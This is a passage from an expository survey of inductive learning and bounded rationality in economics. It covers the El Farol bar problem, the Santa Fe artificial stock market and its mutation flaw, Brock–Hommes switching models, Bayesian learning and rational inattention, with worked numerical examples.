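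Arthur also claimed that the bar problem has no deductively rational solution. Zambrano disagrees, because a forecast stated in probabilities can be both correct and available to everyone. But there are many other equilibria. For example, the same 59 people could go every week while the other 41 stayed at home, and nobody would gain by changing. Players could not deduce which 59 should go. In *The Minority Game*, Kets (2007) notes that players of a closely related game could deduce the coin-tossing solution if they all knew that everyone was rational and in the same position. On that reading, Arthur's claim is too strong for his bar, where all 100 people want the same thing. It is more plausible for a stock market, where traders have no reason to think they are alike.

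Zambrano also proved that acting on the most accurate rule is equivalent to making the best choice under a particular belief about attendance that gives more weight to recent weeks. Arthur's people therefore act as if they followed Bayes' rule from an odd starting belief. Since Bayes' rule permits almost any starting belief, inductive reasoning and Bayesian learning are not sharply distinct, and an observer who saw only the decisions could not tell them apart.

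### Changing how people learn

Arthur gave each person a fixed set of rules. He expected that letting people invent cleverer ones would make no qualitative difference, but Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, found that it did. Each of their people started with ten rules that forecast attendance as a weighted sum of up to ten past weeks. Before every decision, each person made a slightly altered copy of each rule, scored all twenty on the past twelve weeks and kept the best ten, repeating the whole process ten times. In 300 trials of 982 weeks, average attendance after the first 100 weeks was 56.3. The standard deviation in a typical trial was 17.6, and no trial settled near 60.

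Fogel and colleagues concluded that such systems do not converge. Their result differs less from Arthur's than they suggest, because only average attendance settled in his model. Their low average may also reflect their choice of rules. Challet and colleagues object that the weights in such a rule should add up to one, since otherwise its forecasts are systematically too high or too low. In Bruce Edmonds's version, as Zambrano describes it, people's rules evolved and people could talk to one another, and attendance fluctuated around 60. In *El Farol Revisited*, by Luş, Aydın and colleagues, people dropped a rule as soon as it gave bad advice and picked another at random. Average attendance came close to the threshold, but was a little below it whenever the threshold was more than half the population.

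The constant turnover of rules is less robust. In *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, people learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has worked for them, and split into one group that always goes to the bar and another that almost never does. Real people seem to fall somewhere between constant turnover and this fixed split. Zambrano reports an experiment by Leady in which average attendance was about 60%, although the players never reached an equilibrium. Kets also finds that groups in related experiments come close to the equilibrium, but individuals do not play the equilibrium strategies.

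Physicists turned the bar problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, such as buying or selling, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player has a few random rules, each of which gives a choice for every possible record of the last m winning sides. There are 2^m such records, so a memory of three rounds gives 8 records and 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Kets explains that the size of the swings in the number of players on each side depends on 2^m divided by the total number of players. When this ratio is low, many players follow similar rules and crowd onto the same side, so the swings are larger than if players tossed coins. When it is very high, play is close to random. In between, players do better than they would by tossing coins, and 101 players with two rules each do best with a memory of about five rounds.

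Both games have negative feedback, like Muth's market for crops, since a seat is worth less if many people want it. Shares in the pricing model have positive feedback, so a forecast that everyone makes nearly comes true. Arthur and his colleagues needed an artificial stock market to study shared beliefs that support themselves, because the bar game cannot produce them.

### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

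Arthur and colleagues used the demand formula of the pricing model, with 25 traders, 25 shares and a dividend that wanders slowly around its average. Each trader has 100 rules, each with a condition and a forecast. The conditions refer to twelve yes-or-no facts about the market. Six compare the price with a rough measure of fundamental value, today's dividend divided by the interest rate. Four "technical" ones compare the price with its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The other two are controls, one always true and one always false. For each fact, a rule requires "yes", requires "no" or ignores it, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible conditions.

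One rule might be that if the price is above its five-period average, next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of today's price plus dividend. With a price of 60 and a dividend of 3, the forecast is 60.48. A trader forecasts with the most accurate of the rules whose conditions the market currently meets, and trades on that forecast. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, replaces the trader's worst rules with new ones, made by combining two good rules (crossover) or by copying one with random changes (mutation).

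The researchers ran the market 25 times for 250,000 periods at each of two learning speeds. All traders began with forecasts scattered around the rational one. With slow learning, when the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, the price soon converged to its rational-expectations value and traders stopped using the technical conditions. With fast learning, when it ran every 250 periods, small bubbles and crashes appeared, and the use of technical conditions grew until about period 150,000 and then persisted. Volatility also clustered, as it does in real markets. About 7,784 shares changed hands per 10,000 periods with fast learning, against 2,461 with slow learning. Excess kurtosis, the measure of fat tails, was 0.34 against 0.01.

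Arthur and colleagues attributed the faster market's behaviour to beliefs that confirm one another. If enough traders happen to hold rules that predict a rise after a rise, their buying pushes the price up, the rules score well and more traders use them. They also took successful traders out of the market, froze their rules and put them back much later. These traders then did worse than average, so the market had changed in the meantime. Arthur and colleagues thought they had reconciled two camps, because one model could produce both the economists' efficient market and the traders' market of moods and trends.

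The evidence for the traders' market was modest. An excess kurtosis of 0.34 is far below the 3 to 10 typical of daily returns, and the standard deviation of returns was almost the same at both speeds. Arthur and colleagues called the faster speed more realistic, but that claim is hard to check because a period in the model doesn't correspond to any particular length of time.

### A fault in the mutation step

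Arthur and colleagues varied the model's settings and learning mechanism, and reported that the complex behaviour was not an artefact. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, rebuilt the program and found that part of this behaviour was an artefact of how mutation changed the conditions.

When the program mutated a position that required "yes" or "no", it switched to the opposite requirement with probability 1/3 and to "ignore" with probability 2/3. When it mutated an "ignore", the result was "yes", "no" or "ignore", with probability 1/3 each. Let P be the share of positions that require something. After mutation, the share among the mutated positions is

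P × 1/3 + (1 − P) × 2/3 = (2 − P) / 3

The designers believed that mutation left the share of positions that set a condition unchanged on average, but that is true only if the share is one half. If a tenth of the positions set a condition, 63% of the mutated ones will. The program mutated each position in a copied rule with a probability of only 3%, so a single round raises the share from 10% to 11.6%. Further rounds raise it towards one half, whether or not the conditions help anyone to forecast. The share never came near one half in practice, because the program penalised complicated rules and replaced only a fifth of a trader's rules at a time. But the faster learners ran the genetic algorithm four times as often, so mutation raised the share in their rules more often. They would have accumulated more technical conditions than the slow learners even if the conditions were useless.

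Ehrentreich rewrote the mutation step so that it added conditions only as often as the trader's rules already contained them, counting technical and fundamental conditions separately. He also added a check that removed contradictions, such as a rule requiring the price to be above fundamental value but not above seven eighths of it. Technical trading then did not emerge at any learning speed. In the long run, traders dropped every condition, including fundamental ones, and forecast from the last price and dividend alone.

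A broken learning system might have produced the same result, so Ehrentreich tested the system on a dividend that jumped up and down at regular intervals. Traders then made heavy use of some conditions, forecast much better than traders who had none, and grew richer. The system could therefore find patterns, but there were no lasting ones to find with the original random dividend.

Ehrentreich's repair is also biased, however. A trader who has dropped the last technical condition can never try one again, because mutation adds new ones at the existing rate, which is now zero. He knew this but left out the obvious remedy, a small minimum rate, to show the pull towards zero more clearly. Conditions that help only slightly, or only for a time, could therefore disappear by chance and never return. His result is strong evidence against the self-sustaining technical trading of the original model,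 but weaker evidence that trend rules are never worth using.

It also undermines the conclusion that Joshi, Parker and Bedau drew from the original market, that technical trading is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader would gain by adopting it whatever the others did, but all would end up poorer. In the corrected market, traders with access to technical conditions did slightly better only at the start, before the price had settled.

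### Two price regimes without chart reading

The correction did not remove the effect of learning speed on prices. Ehrentreich compared his runs with the published results of the original program. The last column gives the share of runs in which a statistical test detected volatility clustering.

| Genetic algorithm runs | Program | Excess kurtosis | Shares traded per period | Runs with clustering |
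|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 periods | Original | 0.072 | 0.355 | 44% |
| Every 1,000 periods | Corrected | 0.004 | 0.244 | 20% |
| Every 250 periods | Original | 0.320 | 0.706 | 100% |
| Every 250 periods | Corrected | 0.001 | 0.271 | 40% |
| Every 20 periods | Corrected | 0.050 | 0.876 | 48% |
| Every period | Corrected | 9.046 | 1.359 | 100% |

Faster learning still leads to more trading and more variable prices. Since the traders no longer use any conditions, these effects must come from differences in the numbers they use to turn today's price and dividend into a forecast. The learning speed that produced the traders' market in the original program now gives almost the same prices as slow learning. Fat tails like those of real markets appear only when the genetic algorithm runs in every period, and the market is then unrealistic in other ways. Successive price errors have a correlation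 of 0.49, whereas successive returns in real markets are almost uncorrelated, and the extra return on shares is 25%, against about 1.5% at the slower speeds. The fat tails may just be noise from traders replacing a fifth of their rules every period.

Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent had predicted to Arthur and Holland that adaptive traders in such a market would quickly find the standard solution. The corrected model largely supports this prediction at moderate learning speeds. It also answers part of Arthur's argument, since traders who cannot deduce the rational forecast can still reach it by trial and error. But the design makes this easy, because the traders start near the rational forecast and it has the same form as their rules, so they only have to find the right values for two numbers. Real traders may not have such convenient rules. Ehrentreich adds that real investors may be too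 impatient, or may retire too soon, to discover that a pattern is worthless. At some learning speeds, his simulated traders needed a great many rounds of the genetic algorithm to give up fundamental conditions.

He suspected that technical trading failed to take hold because his traders influenced one another only through the price. A few might follow a trend for a while, but they could not agree on a rule, so there were never enough of them to keep the trend going. He suggested letting traders communicate and copy one another. Coordination is much easier in models where everyone switches between the same few fixed rules according to how well each has recently done.

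## The view that traders switch between a few simple rules

Brock and Hommes designed their model as a simpler version of the Santa Fe market. Traders choose from two, three or four forecasting rules instead of hundreds of thousands, so economists can work out much of the model's behaviour on paper. Dieci and He (2018) explain in *Heterogeneous Agent Models in Finance* that large simulations are more flexible and can include far more detail, but that with a few rules it is easier to see which behaviour causes which outcome.

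### Choosing a rule by its results

In Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, every trader uses the demand formula of the pricing model and expects the correct dividend. Traders differ only in how they forecast the price. Each period they choose a rule by its performance, which is the profit it earned last period minus the cost of using it:

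U = (price + dividend − (1 + r) × previous price) × shares held − C

The cost C is close to zero for a rule that uses only past prices and higher for one that requires studying a company's accounts and prospects. Brock and Hommes mostly leave out earlier profits to keep the mathematics manageable.

Traders do not judge performance perfectly. Each sees every rule's U with a random error and picks the rule that looks best. If the errors follow what statisticians call a double exponential distribution and there are very many traders, the share of traders who use rule h is

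n_h = exp(βU_h) / [exp(βU_1) + exp(βU_2) + … + exp(βU_H)]

where H is the number of rules. This is the discrete-choice formula, and β is the intensity of choice, which is larger when the errors are smaller. Suppose there are two rules and one has earned 1 more than the other. If β is zero, the errors swamp the difference and half the traders use each rule. If β is 1, 73% use the better one, and if β is 3, 95% do. As β approaches infinity, everyone does. Only the product of β and the profit difference matters, so a value of β means little without the units in which profit is measured.

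### When a good forecast stops paying

Brock and Hommes first used this formula in 1997, for a crop market with negative feedback like Muth's. Growers can either use a free forecast that last season's price will repeat, or pay for a rational-expectations forecast, which accounts for what all the other growers will do.

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives an example in which each $1 rise in the price growers expect lowers the actual price by $2.70. The rational forecast costs 1 per season and raises profit by 0.675 times the square of the price change since last season, so it is worth buying only if the price changes by more than about 1.22.

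Suppose β is infinite and the price starts 0.10 above the level that balances supply and demand. Growers use the free forecast, and the price falls to 0.27 below that level, then rises to 0.73 above it. The last change was 1.00, so the rational forecast would have added only 0.67 to profit, and growers still do not buy it. The next price is 1.97 below the balancing level. The rational forecast would have added 4.9 that season, so everyone buys it and the price returns to the balancing level. The two forecasts are now identical, so nobody has a reason to pay for the rational one. Growers go back to the free forecast, and the next small disturbance starts another swing.

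In Grossman and Stiglitz's account, traders settle on the amount of research that just covers its cost. Brock and Hommes's growers instead use last season's profits to decide whether to pay for good forecasts, so too few of them pay and then too many do. The good forecasters correct the price, which removes the reason to pay for their method, so they don't drive out the bad ones as Friedman expected.

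### Fundamentalists against trend followers

The 1998 model applies the same idea to shares, where feedback is positive. Let x be the price minus the fundamental value. The pricing equation then becomes

(1 + r) × x = average forecast of next period's x

Fundamentalists pay C and forecast that x will be zero. Trend followers pay nothing and forecast g times the last x they have seen, so they extrapolate the gap between price and value. If r is 0.05, g is 1.2 and n is the share of trend followers, then

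x this period = (1.2n / 1.05) × x last period

With 80% trend followers, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.91. With 90% it grows to 1.03. The dividing line is 1.05/1.2, or 87.5%.

How many trend followers there are depends on the cost of being a fundamentalist. When the price is at fundamental value, nobody expects a gain or holds any shares, so neither rule earns a trading profit. The only difference in performance is C, and the discrete-choice formula gives

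share of trend followers = 1 / (1 + exp(−βC))

The share of traders who follow the trend exceeds 87.5% when βC is above ln 7, or about 1.95. If C is 1 and β is 1, 73% follow the trend and small gaps close. If β is 3, 95% do, and even the smallest gap grows.

Hommes treats a higher β as a higher degree of rationality, because traders pick the better rule more reliably. Surprisingly, a higher β also destabilises the market, because near fundamental value the better rule is the cheap one. Some traders there still pay for research that currently earns them nothing. This is a mistake by the model's measure, but it keeps the price steady, and fewer traders make it when β is high. If research were free, half the traders would remain fundamentalists near fundamental value whatever β was, and small gaps between the price and that value would close.

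What happens to a growing gap depends on whether it grows faster than the interest rate. If everyone follows the trend, the gap grows by 14% a period. A fundamentalist who shorts a share at 70, when its fundamental value is 60, then has to buy it back at 71.43 and loses 0.93 after interest and the dividend, in addition to C. More traders abandon the fundamentalist rule, and the price never comes back. With these numbers, any small disturbance has this outcome if βC is above about 2.43. If βC is between 1.95 and 2.43, a small gap grows by less than 5% a period, and the price can settle at a constant distance from fundamental value.

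Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, warn that prices may go to infinity whenever g is above (1 + r)², which is 1.1025 in this example. They mostly avoid this by using a higher interest rate, with r = 0.10, g = 1.2 and C = 1. If β is 3.6, about 97% of traders follow the trend when the price is near fundamental value. The gap between price and fundamental value then grows by about 6% a period, which is less than the interest rate, so betting against an overpriced share always makes money. But the profit rises roughly with the square of the gap, so when the gap is small, the profit does not cover the cost of research.

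The table traces one bubble from these equations, with aσ² set to 1. In period 0 the gap is 1 and has been growing by about 6% a period.

| Period | Gap between price and value | Share following the trend | Fundamentalists' profit before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 | 97% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 96% | 0.16 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 17 | 1.71 | 85% | 0.62 |
| 18 | 1.40 | 75% | 0.90 |
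| 19 | 0.69 | 45% | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.54 |

The gap takes fifteen periods to rise from 1 to its peak and only five to fall almost to zero. Once the price begins to fall, fundamentalists earn more, so more traders adopt their rule and the price falls faster. After the crash, traders no longer need to know the fundamental value, so they drift back to the free rule, and the gap takes roughly seventy periods to reach 1 again.

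In this example the price stays at fundamental value if β is below about 2.4. Between about 2.4 and 3.3 it settles at a constant distance above or below that value. At higher values of β it cycles, and at still higher values its path becomes chaotic, meaning that it follows an exact rule but tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different prices. Brock and Hommes called this sequence a rational route to randomness. Hommes and Wagener report that giving traders more memory, so that they judge rules over a longer record, produces much the same sequence as raising β.

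The example is awkward because trend followers must know the fundamental value to multiply the gap by 1.2, yet fundamentalists pay to learn that value. Hommes replies that rules using past prices alone give similar results.

### Calm and turbulent periods

Volatility clusters in these models because fundamentalists absorb shocks, trend followers amplify them, and the mix of the two changes gradually.

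The same process can create fat tails. Suppose that returns follow the bell curve every day, with a standard deviation of 1% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth. Taken together, these returns have fat tails even though no single day's distribution does. Their excess kurtosis is 5.3, which is typical of real daily returns.

Periods of calm and turbulence can also arise without switching. *Heterogeneous Agent Models in Financial Markets* (He, Li and Zheng, 2019) surveys models in which the same traders and settings can produce either a stable price or a cycle. In one simulation the price starts at 101, one point above its fundamental value. It settles down if the average past price that trend followers use as their benchmark is 100, but if that average is 99, the recent rise looks steeper and the price keeps swinging several points either side of 100. Random shocks can push such a market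 back and forth between the two patterns. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) studies volatility clustering in a market of fundamentalists and trend followers who switch rules according to performance. The trend followers' forecasts depend on how far the price is from fundamental value, which also stops prices from going to infinity.

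The best-known attempt to match the statistics of real returns is Lux and Marchesi's 1999 paper *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*. It simulates fundamentalists and "chartists", who follow price trends and one another. Optimistic chartists buy a fixed amount and pessimistic ones sell it. They change mood according to what most other chartists think and which way the price is moving. Fundamentalists buy more the further the price falls below fundamental value. A trader who meets someone from the other group may join it, and is more likely to if its strategy looks more profitable. A dealer raises or lowers the price a cent at a time, depending on whether there are more buyers or sellers.

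When the price is near fundamental value and optimists and pessimists are about equal in number, no strategy earns more than another. Hommes explains that the share of chartists then wanders almost at random. If it passes a critical level, the market becomes unstable and small disturbances grow into large price changes. These changes create profit opportunities for fundamentalists, so chartists switch to fundamentalist strategies and the market calms down.

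In Lux and Marchesi's model, news about fundamental value was random, with no clustering of its own. Returns still had fat tails with an exponent of about 2.6, which means that a return twice as large is about six times rarer. Under the bell curve, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. Volatility was also persistent, with an index of 0.85, where 0.5 would mean no long memory.

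The simulations used about 500 traders, however, and Egenter, Lux and Stauffer found that the clustering tends to vanish as the number grows. Hommes attributes this to the law of large numbers, because random swings in mood average out in a large crowd and fundamentalists come to dominate. Real markets have millions of traders, so the explanation seems to work only if they act in a much smaller number of groups. The persistence is also in dispute. *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reports a later simulation with the original settings in which the memory of past volatility faded exponentially, which is faster than in real markets.

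The exact way traders switch seems to matter less. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) compared the discrete-choice formula with Lux-type switching in the same model, and the results did not differ qualitatively.

### The modeller chooses the rules

All these results depend on rules that an economist chose. In the two-rule example, the price always returns to fundamental value if g is below 1.05, so the bubbles come from setting g to 1.2. The trend followers also never revise g, however many crashes they experience. Ehrentreich's simulated traders could adjust their forecasts, and they ended up close to the rational forecast unless they changed their rules very often.

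Brock, Hommes and Wagener answered part of this criticism in 2005 by drawing a large number of rules at random. In the simplest version, which Hommes and Wagener describe, each rule forecasts a constant gap, positive or negative, and the gaps average zero. There is no trend following and no cost of research. If shares have just earned more than the interest rate, the optimistic rules have made money, and the more optimistic they were, the more they have made. Traders move towards them and the average forecast rises. The fundamental value becomes unstable when

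β × (variance of the forecasts across rules) > aσ²

Instability is therefore more likely when traders switch rules more readily, their rules differ more, they are less averse to risk or shares seem less risky. This shows that bubbles and swings can arise without a carefully chosen pair of rules. But the modeller still decides what kind of rules to draw and how widely they vary, and the rules then stay fixed.

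Hommes also defends simple rules by arguing that a complicated one would not attract enough followers to move the price. That narrows the choice, but a rule that multiplies the last gap by 1.04 is as simple as one that multiplies it by 1.2, and the two have opposite effects on stability. The intensity of choice is another free parameter. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra tested a version of the model on paid participants in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model* (2018), and they note that estimates of this parameter from market and survey data vary widely. The model is still in use. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) uses it to test methods of fitting simulated markets to data.

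### Could someone who understood the model exploit it?

Muth argued that people will exploit a predictable price pattern until it disappears, and his argument is hard to dismiss for the bubble in the table. Betting against the share makes money in every period before research costs, and only those costs keep traders from doing it. In period 10 a fundamentalist earns 0.16 and pays 1 for research. A fund that traded a hundred times as much would earn about 16 and might pay little more for its research. A few such funds could hold the price close to fundamental value.

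Defenders can reply that the crop model already includes growers who understand it perfectly, and the price still swings because that understanding costs money. Prices can also cycle without research costs. In one example, fundamentalists compete with optimists, who always expect a price above fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect one below it. When β is very high, the price repeats a four-period cycle, and all three groups earn the same average profit. Fundamentalists do not drive the others out, although anyone could learn to predict such a regular cycle.

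Adding trend following makes the price much harder to predict. Hommes and Wagener simulated four rules: one for fundamentalists, two that combine a weak trend with optimism or pessimism, and one that expects the gap between price and fundamental value to grow at the interest rate. Returns were almost uncorrelated from one period to the next. They then tried to forecast returns by finding past stretches that resembled the latest one and averaging what came next. The forecasts were accurate when the market had no random shocks, but quickly got worse as they added noise. They conclude that such a market is nearly efficient in that it offers no easy profits, but inefficient in that prices stay away from fundamental value for long periods.

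The failure of one forecasting method does not show that all would fail, and Hommes and Wagener themselves found a strategy that did better. They added a fifth rule that copied whichever of the other four had earned most in the last period, but switched back to the fundamentalist forecast when the price was more than 0.5 from fundamental value. In their simulation, it accumulated more wealth than any other rule. It also made the price swings somewhat smaller, as Muth would have predicted.

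Hommes and Wagener take this as evidence that traders have good reason to keep switching, though they call the strategy very risky. It works only for someone who knows the fundamental value and sells before the bubble bursts. The limit of 0.5 suited the bubbles in that simulation, but if many traders knew of such a limit, each would want to sell just before the others did. Real traders also do not know the fundamental value or how far the next bubble will go, so they have to estimate both from past prices and dividends.

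## The view that traders are rational but must learn and ration their attention

A trader who has to estimate a share's fundamental value will often get it wrong, even with flawless reasoning. Some economists therefore argue that many apparent errors in markets are the best judgements anyone could make with limited data and attention. In their theories, traders fall short of optimising only because they start without the right probabilities or lack the attention to study everything.

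### An average that was too high

Suppose a company's yearly dividends vary at random around a mean of 3, with a standard deviation of 2. With interest at 5% and investors who are indifferent to risk, the share's fundamental value is 60. Investors do not know the mean and can estimate it only from the 24 dividends they have seen. These average 3.5, so they price the share at 3.5/0.05, or 70. An average at least this high would occur by chance about one time in nine.

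Suppose a share's dividends have a true mean of 3, but the first 24 averaged 3.5. At an interest rate of 5%, investors who estimate the mean from past dividends will price the share at 70 and expect to earn 3.50 in the next period. The next dividend will be 3 on average, which would lower the 25-year average to 3.48 and the price to 69.60, so an owner will earn only 2.60 on average. If the first 24 dividends had averaged 2.5, the price would have been 50, and an owner would have earned 3.40 on average instead of the expected 2.50. Returns therefore tend to be lower than investors expect after high prices and higher after low prices. An analyst who knew the true mean would say that investors overreact to past dividends.

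Timmermann (1993), in *How Learning in Financial Markets Generates Excess Volatility and Predictability*, simulated investors who estimate dividend growth, and found that learning may help to explain both excess volatility and predictable returns. Lewellen and Shanken (2002), in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, extended the idea to investors who follow Bayes' rule exactly, and showed why they could not have exploited the predictability. For example, investors who began with no opinion about the mean dividend, and have seen an average of 3.5, think a true mean of 4 as likely as a true mean of 3. If it is 4, the share is worth 80 and is a bargain at 70. If it is 3, the share is overpriced. Investors know that prices tend to reverse, but not whether today's price is too high or too low.

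Learning also makes prices more volatile. The true expected dividend in the example never changes, yet a dividend that is 2 above the average so far raises the price by 1.60. An analyst who assumed that investors knew the true expected dividend would call this excess volatility.

Lewellen and Shanken simulated a market 2,500 times, with 15 shares that all had the same true expected dividend. Shares with high prices later earned less than shares with low prices, after allowing for market risk. The average t-statistic was −3.75, and researchers usually take anything beyond 2 in either direction as evidence of a real effect. Researchers testing this market would have concluded that it was inefficient, although every investor had used all the available information correctly.

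Investors usually know something before the data arrive. If they start out as confident that the mean dividend is 3 as they would be after seeing 24 dividends with that average, the same lucky run raises their estimate only to 3.25 and the price to 65. Lewellen and Shanken also studied a company whose mean dividend occasionally changes. Investors who expect bigger changes than occur react too strongly to each dividend, and prices later reverse, while those who expect smaller changes react too slowly, so price rises tend to continue. Volatility jumps after each change and then falls as investors learn, which resembles volatility clustering.

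### More clues than companies

Real investors have to learn about far more than one average. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, studied investors who can see hundreds of characteristics of each company but do not know how strongly each one predicts profits. With as many characteristics as companies, an ordinary regression fits the last period's growth exactly, including the part due to luck. If investors used it to forecast the next period, the variance of their errors would be twice the variance of the unpredictable part of growth.

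Sensible investors know that most characteristics cannot matter very much, so they shrink their estimates of the effects towards zero. Their forecasts still reflect some luck, and they now give real effects too little weight. If their starting beliefs match the true spread of the effects, these two errors offset each other, and nobody can predict returns in advance.

An analyst can still find patterns in past data. Martin and Nagel simulated a market with 1,000 companies in which investors had learned for four periods, each standing for about a decade. With more than 500 characteristics, a test designed to wrongly reject efficiency 5% of the time rejected it more than 90% of the time. If nearly 1,000 researchers each tested one characteristic, with a correction for the number of tests, the chance that at least 20 of them would announce a discovery was about 80% instead of the intended 5%.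 Yet a portfolio that used one period's discoveries to pick shares for another period earned nothing on average.

Martin and Nagel conclude that patterns are informative only if they hold up on new data. Lewellen and Shanken are less optimistic about tests on new data. In their market, a rule such as "hold the share only when it costs less than 60" earns a profit on average over many possible histories, whatever the true mean, although investors at any given moment correctly see no reason to follow it. The disagreement comes from investors' starting beliefs. Lewellen and Shanken's investors begin by thinking a mean of 300 as plausible as a mean of 3, so they don't discount lucky runs at all, whereas Martin and Nagel's investors discount them by the right amount. When Martin and Nagel gave investors starting beliefs that were too vague or too firm, returns became predictable on new data as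 well. The result of a test on new data therefore depends on whether investors started with good beliefs as well as on whether they reasoned well.

They also tried to predict American share returns using 238 predictors, made up of each share's returns over the previous ten years and the squares of those returns. Looking back over 1971 to 2019, they found several well-known patterns, including momentum, in which shares that have done well over the past year tend to keep doing well. They then estimated the relationship between the predictors and returns on twenty years of data at a time and used it to forecast the following month. The forecasts had some value in the earlier decades and almost none in recent years.

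Learning from good starting beliefs can explain why the patterns look stronger in hindsight, but not why the early forecasts worked. Martin and Nagel suggest that investors decades ago could not process each share's price history as well as investors can today.

### Facts that take a lifetime to learn

Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) argue in *Learning about the Long Run* that some facts about markets take many decades to learn, even for professionals who follow the data constantly. This is their answer to the objection that people should have learned the basic facts by now. In professional forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from 1981 to 2019, they found that forecasts for a year ahead were too high by 0.70 percentage points on average, and that errors tended to be followed by errors in the same direction.

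Temporary and permanent changes in interest rates look much the same when they happen. It takes years to tell them apart, so even a long record contains few useful examples. Farmer and colleagues gave simulated forecasters the actual interest rates from 1951 onwards and had them update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. These forecasters initially believed that most changes were temporary and would be half gone in about eight months. When rates fell for decades after the early 1980s, they kept expecting a rebound. Their year-ahead forecasts were too high by 0.51 percentage points on average, and their errors persisted about as much as those of real forecasters.

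Farmer and colleagues also ran a separate simulation in which they set the true behaviour of interest rates. After 70 years, the forecasters in it were still far from the truth. The value of a share depends heavily on the long-run growth of dividends, which is probably hard to learn for the same reason.

### Learning from prices

The investors considered so far know exactly how a record of dividends translates into a price, so they learn nothing from the price itself. The investors in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (Adam, Marcet and Nicolini, 2016) understand how dividends behave but not how the market sets prices, so they estimate price growth from past prices.

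The pricing model shows why this matters. Suppose the expected dividend stays at 3, the interest rate is 5%, and everyone expects the price p to grow at rate g. The forecast is then (1 + g)p, and the price must satisfy p = ((1 + g)p + 3)/1.05, which gives

p = 3 / (0.05 − g)

With no expected growth, the price is 60. If investors come to expect growth of 0.5% a period, the price rises 11% to 66.67. They see that prices have grown much faster than they forecast and raise their forecast again. In the table, they change their expected growth each period by 2% of the latest forecasting error.

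| Period | Expected growth | Price | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.50% | 66.67 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.71% | 69.97 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 71.38 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.82% | 71.79 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.82% | 71.71 | −0.1% |
| 10 | 0.69% | 69.62 | −0.6% |

The boom sustains itself only while expected growth keeps rising. Once expectations level off, so does the price, and investors who expected 0.8% growth are disappointed. They lower their forecast, which lowers the price and disappoints them again. The boom can therefore end without any bad news about dividends.

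Adam and colleagues compared a fuller version of this model with American data from 1927 to 2012. The standard deviation of quarterly share returns was 11.4%, about four times that of dividend growth. The ratio of prices to quarterly dividends was less than 30 in 1932 and nearly 350 in 2000. If investors in the model had rational expectations, this ratio would be constant. When investors learn instead, the model reproduces the volatility of returns, the long swings in the ratio, and the tendency of a high ratio to precede poor returns over five years. It explains up to half of the large gap between the average returns on shares and on safe bonds. A formal test rejects the model if it has to match both averages, but not if the bond return is left out (p = 7.1%).

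Whether these investors are rational depends on the definition. Adam and colleagues call them "internally rational" because they choose the best plan given their beliefs and update those beliefs consistently. The investors believe that price growth has a component that shifts slowly over time. If that is so, Bayes' rule requires them to raise their forecast a little whenever price growth beats it. But they also expect the price to rise because it has risen, as trend followers do. In the table, they know that dividends are not growing, yet they expect the price to keep growing. They cannot work out that the price should be 60 because they do not know what other investors believe. Arthur gives the same reason for thinking that traders have to reason inductively.

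Brock and Hommes's trend followers switch between rules but never revise them, while Adam and colleagues' investors keep one method and revise their estimate after every error. These investors' beliefs also passed a statistical test against actual American share prices, so a careful investor would have had little reason to give them up. An observer with only a few years of forecasts would still struggle to tell the two kinds of trader apart.

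### Paying for attention

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders decide whether to buy a piece of information. But even free data take time to study. In 2003 the American economist Christopher Sims proposed a more general theory, now called rational inattention, in which people can process only a limited amount of information and make the best use of that capacity.

Sims took his measure of information from communication theory. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that people can partly guess contains less. If a firm has a two-thirds chance of being sound, finding out whether it is sound takes 0.92 of a bit. For a quantity that follows the bell curve,

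bits = log₂(standard deviation before / standard deviation after)

Each bit therefore halves the remaining standard deviation. In a common version of the theory, each bit of attention takes a fixed amount of effort, and people keep attending until the next bit would not be worth the effort.

Suppose a bit of information costs $2 and a trader's expected loss, in dollars, equals the variance of the forecast error. Share A's value has a standard deviation of $4. The first bit about it cuts the variance from 16 to 4 and saves $12, and the second cuts it from 4 to 1 and saves $3. A third would save only 75 cents, so the trader stops at two. Share B's value has a standard deviation of $1. The first bit would save 75 cents, so the trader ignores news about B. If the trader's position in B grew until the same error cost ten times as much, the first bit would save $7.50 and the trader would start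 to follow it.

The theory predicts that people will ignore small matters completely, study volatile ones, give more attention as the stakes rise, and react too little to news. A trader who takes in one bit of information moves their forecast, on average, only three quarters of the way to the truth, which looks like a mistake to anyone who has already studied the figures.

Simon objected to treating satisficers as optimisers because people do not know how much effort thinking will take, and his objection also applies here. To decide how closely to study share B, the trader must already know how much its value might vary and what an error would cost. Deciding what to study may be harder than valuing the share. Defenders can reply, as Friedman did about billiards, that people may learn roughly where attention is worthwhile without calculating it. The theory must then be tested against what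 people actually attend to.

### A test on fund managers

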